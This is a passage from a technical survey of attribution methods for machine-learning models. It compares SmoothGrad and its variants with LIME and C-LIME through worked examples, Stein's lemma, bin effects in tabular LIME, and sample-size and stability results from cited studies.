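Wang and colleagues prove a different bound, based on the size of the model's output. If |f| never exceeds F, the Lipschitz constant is at most 2F/σ². This bound is useful for class probabilities, which cannot exceed 1 however steep the gradient is. For a model with F = 1 and G = 100, the gradient-based bound at σ = 0.1 is about 800 and the output-based bound is 200. At σ = 0.01, the gradient-based bound is smaller, at about 8,000 compared with 20,000. The output-based bound does not apply to the two-feature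 model, whose output has no maximum.

They also tested stability on trained image classifiers by searching for a small change to each image that altered the attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted class. SmoothGrad's attributions were more stable than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on most measures. The guarantee covers only the expected explanation, which has no sampling error.

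### Why the signs matter

Averaging removes the ripple only because positive and negative gradients cancel, which they cannot do if absolute values are taken first. In the sine example, once the neighbourhood covers several waves, the mean gradient is 1 but the mean absolute gradient is about 3.25. The second figure is larger because it counts all the output's movement up and down per unit of x, while the mean gradient counts only the net rise.

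Researchers don't always say clearly whether they average signed gradients or their absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues' formula averages signed gradients. They found that taking absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, possibly because the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient where a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. One can take the absolute value after averaging, because small noise doesn't turn a dark ball white, so the gradients at the noisy copies still share the sign that reflects the ball's colour.

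*BayesGrad* (2018), which explains networks that work on graphs, defines SmoothGrad differently. Its version takes the norm of the gradient at each noisy copy before averaging, which removes the signs, so positive and negative values can't cancel. For the sine function, this version would return 3.25 instead of 1.

Two variants of SmoothGrad also keep the ripple. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the square of each feature's gradient over the noisy copies. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over the copies, which equals the mean square minus the square of the mean. In the sine example, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 13.5, of which 1 comes from the steady slope and 12.5 from the ripple. VarGrad removes the steady part and gives 12.5. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore ranks features by both their net effect and how much their gradient fluctuates, while VarGrad ranks them by the fluctuation alone.

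| Model and input | SmoothGrad | Mean absolute gradient | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x, at any x | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| x + 0.01·sin(500x), wide neighbourhood | 1 | 3.25 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Absolute value of x, at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, x − 1), at 0.9 with σ = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The linear model in the top row gets a VarGrad score of zero, although its output depends entirely on x. The absolute value function gets a SmoothGrad score of zero at x = 0, although moving x in either direction raises the output, because the slopes on the two sides cancel. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this cancellation to the symmetry of the neighbourhood. A symmetric average of signed gradients captures only the part of the change in output that switches sign when the change in input does.

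They prefer squared gradients because squares cannot cancel. But their formula for SmoothGrad-Squared includes a factor that suppresses high frequencies as σ grows, and the sine example contradicts it. As the neighbourhood widens, the mean squared gradient approaches 13.5 at every x, and the ripple contributes 12.5 of that. The squared score is therefore steady but still consists mostly of fluctuation. The formula is wrong because it multiplies the model's spectrum by that of the noise, whereas weighting a squared gradient by the noise density requires a convolution of the two.

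### The claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, accept that SmoothGrad's maps look better than plain gradients but deny that smoothing is the reason. They expand the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around x and average the result. The odd powers of the noise average to zero. For a single feature, the remaining terms are:

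E[f′(x + ε)] = f′(x) + (σ²/2)·f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8)·f⁗′(x) + …

Here f′, f‴ and f⁗′ are the first, third and fifth derivatives. The full version has similar terms for combinations of features, and a remainder that depends on the largest nearby derivative of the next order. Seo and colleagues point out that the series consists of the original gradient plus higher derivatives, with no term for a smoothed gradient. They conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth, and conjecture that higher derivatives may be connected with good explanations.

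The conclusion does not follow, even for functions with as many derivatives as one likes. In the sine example, each further term multiplies the ripple by another power of (500σ)², with alternating signs:

5·cos(500x) · [1 − (500σ)²/2 + (500σ)⁴/8 − …]

The bracket is the Taylor series of exp(−(500σ)²/2), the same factor that makes the ripple disappear. The higher-derivative terms therefore express the smoothing as a sum of corrections to the original gradient. With σ = 0.001, the first three terms in the bracket add up to 0.883, which is almost exactly right. With σ = 0.01, the terms grow to about 30,000 before they shrink, and they must cancel to leave 0.000004. A truncated series is useless there, although the average itself is well behaved.

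ReLU networks pose a more basic problem, because the theorem assumes that the class score has several continuous derivatives. Before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, a ReLU network's class score is piecewise linear, so its second and higher derivatives are zero within each region and do not exist at the kinks. According to the series, SmoothGrad would then equal the plain gradient at every noise width. For x2 in the two-feature model at (1, 0.9), the series gives 0, but the true average with σ = 0.5 is 0.42. All of the smoothing comes from jumps in the gradient at the kink, which derivatives at one point do not capture.

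*Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) finds a similar failure for derivatives with respect to a network's weights. With ReLUs, averaging the gradient gives the correct gradient of the average output, but averaging second derivatives gives a biased estimate of the average output's second derivatives because the gradient is discontinuous.

Seo and colleagues apply the softmax before taking derivatives. The higher derivatives are then nonzero within each region, but they come only from the softmax's curvature and still miss the kinks. In a footnote, they acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and defend the series by citing proofs that networks can approximate any smooth function. Those proofs concern outputs, and two functions can have nearly equal outputs but very different derivatives. For example, adding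 a small, rapid sine wave to a straight line can change its output by at most 0.01 but its gradient by up to 5.

Replacing the ReLU with a close smooth substitute does not make the series useful either. For example, log(1 + exp(100z))/100 differs from max(0, z) by less than 0.01. Its slope is between 0 and 1, so any average of its slopes is too. Yet with σ = 0.5, the first correction in the series reaches about 120 near the kink, and a closer substitute makes it larger. The series is useful only when σ is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. In that case, it shows that the difference between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient is proportional to σ².

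The second claim, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, is partly right. Adding a linear function to the model shifts the gradient by the same amount at every copy and leaves the variance unchanged, so the gradient's value at x does not matter on its own. But VarGrad still depends on how the gradient varies across the neighbourhood, including its jumps. At (1, 0.9), the series of higher derivatives gives x2 a VarGrad score of zero, but the actual variance is 0.24.

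## How does LIME probe a neighbourhood, and when does it match the averaged gradient?

LIME needs only the model's outputs, not its derivatives, so it can explain decision trees and models that users can only query. It is also widely known. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

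### From masks to attributions

The method of Ribeiro and colleagues has five steps:

1. Split the input into interpretable features, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. The model itself may work with something less readable, such as lists of numbers that stand for words.
2. Make copies of the input with a random selection of these features removed. A mask, which is a list of ones and zeros, records which features each copy keeps.
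3. Run the model on every copy and record the output, for example the probability of the class "cat".
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as its distance from the original input grows.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the masks, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more. Its coefficients are the attributions.

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues limit it to K features. They choose the features with the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the coefficients of the selected features by weighted least squares.

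One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly labels 94% of the test posts. For one post, the words with large attributions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The explanation showed that the classifier was relying on a coincidence in the training data, which its high accuracy had hidden.

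The choice of features limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of image patches can explain that prediction, because it depends on the tone of the whole photograph. A linear surrogate can also fail when the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. The surrogate then fits the sampled outputs poorly, and the user can measure the error and report it with the explanation.

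### Images and tables

The image and tabular versions of LIME follow the same plan but sample very different neighbourhoods.

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default settings. An algorithm first divides the picture into patches, about 60 on average for the photographs they used. LIME then makes 1,000 copies, tossing a fair coin for each patch to decide whether to keep it or fill it with its own average colour. The weight of a copy depends only on the share t of patches that LIME has filled in:

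weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.25

Here the bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weights cannot make the explanation very local, because the coin tosses almost never produce a copy close to the original. With 60 patches, nearly all copies have between 22 and 38 filled in, with weights between 0.72 and 0.29. Fewer than one copy in ten billion has a tenth or less of its patches filled in. The original paper describes a different scheme, which picks the number of patches to keep at random and so produces lightly altered copies much more often.

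For tables of continuous features, such as the amounts on a loan application, removing a feature has no obvious meaning. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the default implementation does instead. It splits each feature's range into four bins that hold equal numbers of training examples. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value within that bin from a truncated Gaussian. The mask contains a one for each feature that landed in the same bin as the original input and a zero for the rest. An attribution therefore applies to a condition such as "income is between 20,000 and 35,000" rather than to income itself.

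These samples also range widely. For a loan application with ten entries, only about one sample in a million stays in the original bin for all ten. The weights do little to correct this. With the default bandwidth that Garreau and von Luxburg give, √(0.75d) for d features, a sample that falls outside every original bin still gets about half the weight of one that stays in them all. LIME also draws each feature independently, so it may combine a high income with a low tax bill even if the training data contain no such person.

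### C-LIME and its slope

To compare LIME with SmoothGrad, Agarwal and colleagues define C-LIME, a simpler version of LIME for continuous features. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does, and fits a linear function of the features themselves, without bins or masks. It weights all samples equally, since Gaussian noise already places more samples near the input than far away. It also has no penalty for using many features.

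With infinitely many samples, we can work out the result exactly. Write a = x + ε for a noisy copy of the input x, and b + w·ε for the surrogate's output at that copy. C-LIME chooses the constant b and the slopes w that minimise the mean squared error:

E[(f(x + ε) − b − w·ε)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(x + ε)], because the noise has mean zero. The constant is therefore the output of the smoothed model at x. Setting the derivatives with respect to w to zero gives

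E[εεᵀ]·w = E[ε·f(x + ε)]

The matrix on the left is the covariance of the noise, Σ. The right-hand side is the covariance between each feature of the noisy copy and the model's output. The slopes are therefore

w = Σ⁻¹·cov(a, f(a))

When the noise is independent with width σ, this reduces to cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ² for feature i, which is the slope of an ordinary regression of the output on that feature alone. When the noise is correlated, the inverse matrix removes the effect of the correlation. For example, if the model is 3·x1 and the noise in its two features has variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the covariances with the output are 3 for x1 and 2.4 for x2, even though the output doesn't depend on x2. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns them into 3 and 0.

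Agarwal and colleagues also solve the problem with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared length of w to the mean squared error. With independent noise, the penalty multiplies every slope by σ²/(σ² + λ). The ranking of the features stays the same, but for σ = 0.5 and λ = 1 each slope shrinks to a fifth of its unpenalized value.

### Stein's lemma

Stein's lemma links these covariances to the gradient. For Gaussian noise and a suitable function f,

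cov(a, f(a)) = Σ·E[∇f(a)]

Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ gives C-LIME's slopes on the left and SmoothGrad's expected value on the right. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the two methods give the same attributions in expectation if they use the same Gaussian noise.

The proof for one feature is short. The Gaussian density p satisfies p′(e) = −(e/σ²)·p(e), so

E[f′(x + ε)] = ∫ f′(x + e)·p(e) de = −∫ f(x + e)·p′(e) de = (1/σ²)·∫ e·f(x + e)·p(e) de

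The last expression is cov(a, f(a))/σ². The second equality follows from integration by parts, which moves the derivative from the model to the Gaussian density. The boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero much faster than an ordinary model's output grows.

In the two-feature model, 3·x1 + max(0, x2 − 1), C-LIME at (1, 0.9) with σ = 0.5 gives slopes of 3 and 0.42 and a constant of 3.15. These are the smoothed model's gradient and output at that point, so C-LIME's surrogate is the smoothed model's tangent there. The same holds for the function with a fast ripple, x + 0.01·sin(500x). C-LIME gets SmoothGrad's slope of 1 without cancelling any gradients, because the ripple in the outputs is so small that it hardly affects a line fitted across several waves.

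### The equivalence in practice

Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on three classification datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Test accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clusters | 1,000 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Online shopping sessions | 12,330 | 11 | 99.8% |
| Polish companies, bankruptcy | 10,503 | 15 | 96.3% |

For each dataset, they trained a network with two layers of ten units. They explained every test example with both methods, using σ = 1, and added up the absolute differences between the two sets of attributions. The average difference fell as the number of samples grew. The methods agreed closely with about 100 samples or more, far fewer than the paper's theoretical bounds require.

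On the bankruptcy data, they also tried variances of 0.01 and 0.1, and agreement came sooner with weaker noise. It came later for a network that they had stopped training early, at 86% accuracy.

The experiment confirms the theorem in an easy setting, using small networks with the ELU activation function, which is much smoother than ReLU. A more demanding test would use a deep ReLU network, where gradients fluctuate over tiny distances. The figure of 100 samples also cannot apply to images, because a least-squares fit to 150,000 colour values has no unique solution with fewer than 150,001 samples. The measure of agreement is absolute, so it shrinks when the attributions are small, as they often are where a classifier's probability is close to 0 or 1.

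Agarwal and colleagues rescaled every feature in the two real datasets to a variance of 1, so noise with σ = 1 spreads the samples about as widely as the whole dataset. At that width, LIME and the averaged gradient can agree without describing how the model behaves near the input.

### Where the theorem fails

The equivalence does not hold for every model. SmoothGrad returns 0 for the earlier step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. C-LIME with σ = 0.5 returns a slope of 0.80 at the step because copies to the right have higher outputs than copies to the left.

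Stein's lemma fails for the step function because its proof uses integration by parts, which requires f to be absolutely continuous. This means that the change in f between any two points must equal the integral of its derivative between them. The step rises by 1, but its derivative integrates to 0. The step function meets the weaker condition that Agarwal and colleagues set, so their statement of the equivalence is too broad. The equivalence does hold for ReLU networks with linear layers, because they have kinks but no jumps.

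For a function of one feature with jumps, we can integrate by parts on each continuous piece and keep the terms at the ends. This gives the exact difference between the two methods:

C-LIME = SmoothGrad + the sum over all jumps of (height of the jump) × p(distance from x to the jump)

A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so the SmoothGrad term is zero and the whole attribution comes from the jumps. With σ = 0.5, a jump of height 1 contributes 0.80 at the input, 0.48 half a unit away and 0.11 a full unit away. For the function x plus a unit step at zero, SmoothGrad gives 1 at the step and C-LIME gives 1.80, so the averaged gradient can look reasonable even though it misses the jump.

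C-LIME still works when the model has jumps because it doesn't use the model's derivative. The smoothed model's output is an average of f weighted by a Gaussian density that moves with x. We can differentiate this average by differentiating the density, which is smooth, and the result is exactly cov(a, f(a))/σ². C-LIME's expected slopes therefore equal the gradient of the smoothed model for any model with bounded outputs.

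The failure also affects stability, because Agarwal and colleagues use the equivalence to extend SmoothGrad's gradient-based bound to C-LIME. A decision tree's gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the bound would be zero and C-LIME would have to give every input the same attributions. Its attributions do vary, since the slope for a single step falls from 0.80 to 0.11 within one unit. Wang and colleagues' output-based bound still holds for C-LIME because it concerns the smoothed model and does not use the original gradient.

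The 0.80 per unit fitted to the step is the slope of the best line through a neighbourhood where the true response is a single jump. Raising x by two units would not raise the output by 1.6, because the output can rise by at most 1.

### Eight methods in one framework

SmoothGrad and C-LIME both fit a linear surrogate to the model over the same neighbourhood. C-LIME fits the surrogate's outputs to the model's outputs, while SmoothGrad fits the surrogate's gradient to the model's gradients. A linear surrogate has the same gradient w everywhere, and the w with the smallest mean squared distance from the model's gradients at the sampled points is their average, which is SmoothGrad's formula.

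Han and colleagues extend this idea to a framework called local function approximation, which covers eight methods, all with linear surrogates. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in the loss, the measure of error that the surrogate is fitted to minimise.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
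| Plain gradient | Input plus Gaussian noise, as σ shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Input multiplied by a number close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Random masks, with nearer masks weighted more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks, with weights from game theory | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature at a time | Outputs |

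Because no surrogate is best in every neighbourhood, two of these methods can disagree without either being wrong.

The framework has the same gap as the equivalence theorem. Han and colleagues argue that if the gradients of the model and the surrogate match perfectly, the two can differ only by a constant. The step function is again an exception, because a constant surrogate matches its gradient wherever that gradient exists, yet the two functions differ by more than a constant.

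The framework also puts LIME in a different group from C-LIME. Han and colleagues do not count the original LIME as true function approximation when the model has continuous inputs, because LIME's surrogate takes ones and zeros instead of those inputs. They test whether a method's surrogate recovers the model when the model is linear. Methods that add continuous noise pass this test and return the model's weights, while methods that multiply the input by a mask or a number return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the model 3·x1, masking x1 to zero gives an attribution of 6 at x1 = 2 and 0 at x1 = 0, although the gradient is 3 at both points.

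They confirmed this with a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. Across 100 test examples, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient returned the regression weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. These products are a reasonable measure of how much each feature contributes compared with a value of zero, but they are on a different scale from gradients, so comparing the two directly makes little sense.

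Masking can also miss a response. The function sin(πx) equals 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so masking x to zero does not change the output. LIME therefore gives x an attribution of 0, even though the gradient at x = 1 is about −3.1.

### What image masks measure

Garreau and Mardaoui derive what image LIME returns in the limit of many samples. For a linear model, the attribution of a patch is the sum over its pixels of

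weight × (pixel value − replacement value)

This result depends heavily on what LIME replaces a patch with, but not on the bandwidth. Suppose a patch has two pixels, with values 0.8 and 0.4 and weights 2 and 1. By default, LIME replaces both values with their average, 0.6, so the attribution is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.2. If LIME fills in the patch with black instead, the attribution is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.0. The gradients in the patch add up to 3 in either case. Under the default, a patch of uniform colour always gets an attribution of 0, because replacing it with its own average changes nothing. The explanation could therefore leave out a stretch of clear sky even if the sky had a large effect on the prediction.

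Masking patches can explain a model with jumps even where its gradient is zero. Garreau and Mardaoui study a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the shape lies inside one patch and LIME masks patches with black, that patch gets an attribution of 1 and all others get 0, which is ideal. If the shape extends over p patches, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the bandwidth is large, because the detector outputs 1 only for masked copies that keep all p patches. With four patches, each attribution is only about 0.13, even though removing any one patch from the original image would change the output from 1 to 0.

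Image LIME resembles one kind of averaged gradient. The gradient at the original picture alone may predict the effect of a mask badly because of saturation. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along the straight line between the original picture and its filled-in version, and added up the results within each patch.

They compared the five highest-scoring patches from each method on 1,000 images at a time, dividing the number of patches that both methods chose by the number that at least one chose. A random choice from 60 patches would score about 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for the much deeper InceptionV3, so the two lists typically shared two or three of their five patches. The deeper the network, the less well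 a linear approximation along one line describes its response to the thousand masks that LIME samples. The link disappears for random forests, which consist of decision trees, because every gradient on the line is zero.

### When tabular LIME loses a feature

Tabular LIME groups feature values into bins, which makes its coefficients differ further from the gradient. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse a simplified version in which the training data are Gaussian and each sample's weight depends on its actual distance from the input. They find that, for a linear model, each feature's coefficient is proportional to the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature, so a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of 0, apart from sampling error.

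Their formula for the factor of proportionality looks complicated but has a simple meaning:

coefficient = slope × (average of the feature inside the input's bin − average outside it)

Both averages use the distance weights. The factor differs from feature to feature, so gradients of equal size can produce coefficients of different sizes. In one experiment with ten features, the model was 10·x1 − 10·x2 and the bandwidth was ν = 1. The coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, which makes x1 seem nearly three times as important as x2. With ν = 0.53, the coefficient of x2 fell to zero but that of x1 did not.

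LIME's coefficient for a feature is zero when the model's weighted average output is the same inside the input's bin as outside it. For example, suppose the model is 10·x, its single feature has a standard normal distribution, and the input is x = 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The gradient is 10 everywhere, but the coefficient depends on the bandwidth ν. It is about 4.3 when ν is large, 1.3 at ν = 1, 0 at ν = 0.69 and −1.1 at ν = 0.5. As ν shrinks, the weighted samples concentrate around the input, which lies to the right of the middle of its bin. The average inside the bin eventually falls below the average outside, so the coefficient becomes negative even though increasing the feature always raises the output.

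Garreau and von Luxburg also tested a non-linear kernel regression that predicted house prices from 13 features. Estimated partial derivatives roughly predicted LIME's coefficients at ν = 1. So tabular LIME can follow the gradient beyond linear models, but it scales each feature's partial derivative by a different factor, which depends on the bandwidth. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients. The surrogate's prediction at the input is also wrong in general, even for a linear model, whereas C-LIME reproduces a linear model exactly.

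In the default version, which Garreau and von Luxburg analyse in their later paper, the weights depend only on how many features have left their bins. For a model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, these weights cancel out. The coefficient is then the average contribution of the feature in the input's bin minus its average contribution in the other three bins. If both features of the two-feature model are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in the training data, the results are:

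| Bin of the feature | Gradient for x1 | LIME for x1 | Gradient for x2 | LIME for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 3 | −3.0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.67 |

At x2 = 1.1, the averaged gradient with σ = 0.5 is 0.58, but LIME gives x2 an attribution of 0 because the feature contributes 0.25 on average both in that bin and over the other three. At x2 = 0.9, the averaged gradient is 0.42 and LIME's coefficient is −0.33. The signs differ because LIME compares the current range of x2 with all the other ranges in the data, while the averaged gradient measures the effect of small changes in x2 from its current value.

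The coefficients depend on the input only through its bins. Apart from random sampling variation between runs, they stay the same while the input moves within a bin and jump when it crosses a boundary. For example, moving x1 from 0.99 to 1.01 changes its coefficient from −1 to 1, although the model is linear in x1. C-LIME has no such boundaries.

The bins also distort LIME's explanations of decision trees, even though LIME can detect the trees' steps. Garreau and von Luxburg report that default LIME produces artefacts on tree-based models that may mislead users. A tree with a single threshold shows one way this can happen. Suppose it outputs 1 when x is above 0.75 and 0 otherwise, and the training data are again spread evenly between 0 and 2. At x = 0.8 the output is 1. But the threshold lies in the middle of the bin from 0.5 to 1, so the average output in that bin is 0.5, compared with 0.67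 across the other three bins. LIME's coefficient is therefore −0.17, which presents the value of x as evidence against an output of 1, even though that value caused it. C-LIME with σ = 0.5 gives a positive coefficient of 0.79.

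## How many samples are needed, and when does sampling add noise of its own?

If an attribution is the average of n independent samples, its sampling error has a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single sample's value. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

For x2 in the two-feature model at (1, 0.9) with σ = 0.5, s is 0.49. The error is therefore 0.07 with 50 copies, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2,400 copies. The value of s depends on the model and on whether the method samples gradients or outputs.

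### Gradient samples and output samples

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 1. Its gradient at every input is the list of those weights, so SmoothGrad is exact after one sample.

An output is a single number that mixes the effects of all 1,000 features. The simplest way to separate them is to estimate each feature's covariance with the output. At every noisy copy, we multiply the noise in feature i by the change in the output, then average over the copies and divide by σ²:

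estimate for feature i = (1/(nσ²)) · Σ εᵢ·(f(x + ε) − f(x))

The change in the output is the sum of all 1,000 noise values. Each sample therefore contributes εᵢ²/σ², which has mean 1 and variance 2, plus 999 products of the form εᵢεⱼ/σ², which have mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging n samples gives an estimate with variance 1,001/n. With 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is about 1, as large as the weight itself. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100,000 samples.

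Even that figure depends on subtracting f(x). If every feature equals 1, then f(x) = 1,000. With σ = 0.1, leaving out the subtraction raises the variance of a single sample from 1,001 to about 100 million.

C-LIME avoids most of this error because least squares estimates all the slopes together, so the noise in one feature no longer disturbs the estimate for another. The fit has 1,001 unknowns (1,000 slopes and a constant), so it needs at least 1,001 samples to have a unique solution. With that many, it recovers every weight exactly.

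For non-linear models, both methods have sampling error. SmoothGrad's depends on how much the gradient varies over the neighbourhood, and C-LIME's on how far the outputs lie from the best-fitting line, relative to σ. The table gives the standard deviation of one attribution before division by √n, using the large-sample formula for C-LIME.

| Model | SmoothGrad | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,000 weights of 1 | 0 | 0 with more than 1,000 samples |
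| Two-feature model, x2 at (1, 0.9), σ = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| x + 0.01·sin(500x), σ = 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.07 |

At the kink, the two methods are about equally noisy. For the function with a ripple, C-LIME is far steadier, because the ripple makes the gradient swing widely but hardly disturbs a fitted line. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad has an error of about 0.5 around the true average of 1, while C-LIME's error is about 0.01. SmoothGrad would need more than 100,000 samples to match that. Gradient samples are better when the gradient changes slowly, but can be much worse when it fluctuates rapidly. However, C-LIME is usually impractical for raw pixels because it needs more samples than there are features.

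### Theoretical bounds

Agarwal and colleagues prove how many samples are enough to bring each method within a distance t of its expected explanation, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For SmoothGrad, the number is

n ≥ C·(G/t)²·ln(d/δ)

where G is the greatest length of the gradient, d is the number of features and C is a constant that they do not specify. A direct calculation gives a more usable figure. The mean squared distance between the average of n gradients and its expected value is at most G²/n, however many features there are. A hundred copies therefore keep the typical error, over the whole list of attributions, to a tenth of G or less.

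For C-LIME, they assume a model whose output lies between −1 and 1, and the bound is

n ≥ C·d·ln(d/δ)/m²

where m is the smallest of tσ², tσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ², and ‖x‖ is the length of the input. Take 15 features, as in their bankruptcy data, with σ = 1, t = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and an input of length 3.9. The bound for C-LIME is about 130,000 times its constant, while the bound for SmoothGrad with G = 1 is about 570 times its own. Because the constants are unknown, these figures show how the requirement grows but not how many samples to take.

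The dependence on ‖x‖ seems to be an artifact of the proof. A linear fit with a constant term has the same slopes wherever we place the origin, so the length of the input should not matter. But the proof uses the formula for a fit without a constant term, which estimates a different quantity. For a model that always outputs 1, with x = 1 and σ = 0.5, that formula gives a slope of 0.8, although the true slope is 0.

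The bound for image LIME is even less practical. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the explanation settles as the number of samples grows, but the number they prove sufficient increases with d⁷·exp(4/ν²), where d is the number of patches and ν is the bandwidth. With 60 patches and the default ν of 0.25, this factor alone exceeds 10⁴⁰, while LIME takes 1,000 samples by default. They acknowledge that their control of the error is "quite poor" when there are many patches or the bandwidth is small.

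### Sample sizes in practice

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how many samples the methods need to give similar explanations for similar inputs. For each test input, they generated ten neighbours by adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01, then explained the input and its neighbours with σ = 1. They found the largest absolute difference between the input's explanation and any neighbour's, and averaged this maximum over the test set.

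On all three datasets, the difference fell towards zero as the number of samples grew. SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 samples, earlier than C-LIME and closer to zero. If each explanation uses its own random samples, the difference includes both sampling error and the real change in the expected explanation between the two inputs. More samples reduce only the sampling error.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME also needed fewer samples to become stable when σ was smaller, whereas the theoretical bound for C-LIME rises as σ approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis. Their networks are also small and smooth, so they are closer to linear in a narrow neighbourhood, which reduces the error of both methods. SmoothGrad's advantage over C-LIME may not hold for deep ReLU networks. Even among the small networks, the one whose training they stopped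 early needed more samples.

Smilkov and colleagues saw little apparent change in SmoothGrad's maps beyond 50 samples, and this is the usual guide for images. They judged this by eye, on the Inception image classifier with noise set to 10% of the range of pixel values. If a pixel's gradient averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 5 across the neighbourhood, its attribution still has a standard error of about 0.7 after 50 samples. A viewer may not notice this error because they see thousands of pixels together, but a program that ranks individual pixels or compares two maps numerically may need many more samples.

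### LIME on nearby inputs

LIME can be less stable than a plain gradient, even though sampling is supposed to make explanations steadier. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation unstable if a slight change to the input alters it, and inconsistent if it changes when the method is run again on the same input. The two problems have different causes, and the plain gradient is never inconsistent.

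In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched near each input for the point that gave the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input, which estimates the local Lipschitz constant. They tested seven methods on a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, using 100 test images. Small changes to the input affected all of the methods, LIME most of all. They concluded that methods that only query the model are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones.

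The gradient was not always stable either. In one photograph, a barely visible change lowered the probability of "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different saliency map.

It is hard to tell how much of LIME's instability in this test is sampling error, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not state whether LIME reused the same random masks for both inputs. If it drew new ones, the ratio could be high even if the expected explanation were the same at both inputs. For example, a sampling difference of 0.05 between inputs 0.01 apart gives a ratio of 5. The search maximizes this ratio, so it would tend to select such chance differences. But it ran for only 40 steps for LIME, compared with 200 for the gradient methods, so it is more likely to have missed LIME's worst cases.

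Sampling error cannot be the whole explanation, though. Adding noise to a digit also dramatically changed the explanations from occlusion, which masks one region at a time and uses no random samples. LIME's coefficients are also on a different scale from gradients, which complicates the comparison because multiplying every attribution by ten multiplies the ratio by ten.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself is not. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones, while someone trying to understand what the model has learned about the world may prefer to see only the influences that persist across the neighbourhood.

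### LIME on the same input

Repeating LIME on one input isolates the sampling error. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 decision trees to classify breast tumours from 30 features. They then ran LIME 100 times on one patient, using 1,000 samples per run and selecting the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order changed between runs.

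Studies usually measure agreement between repeated runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Identical lists score 1. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, ran LIME ten times on one patient from each of three medical datasets. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explained 100 photographs with ten random seeds each.

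| Study | Model explained | Samples per run | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Random forest, breast tumours | 1,000 | 0.59 |
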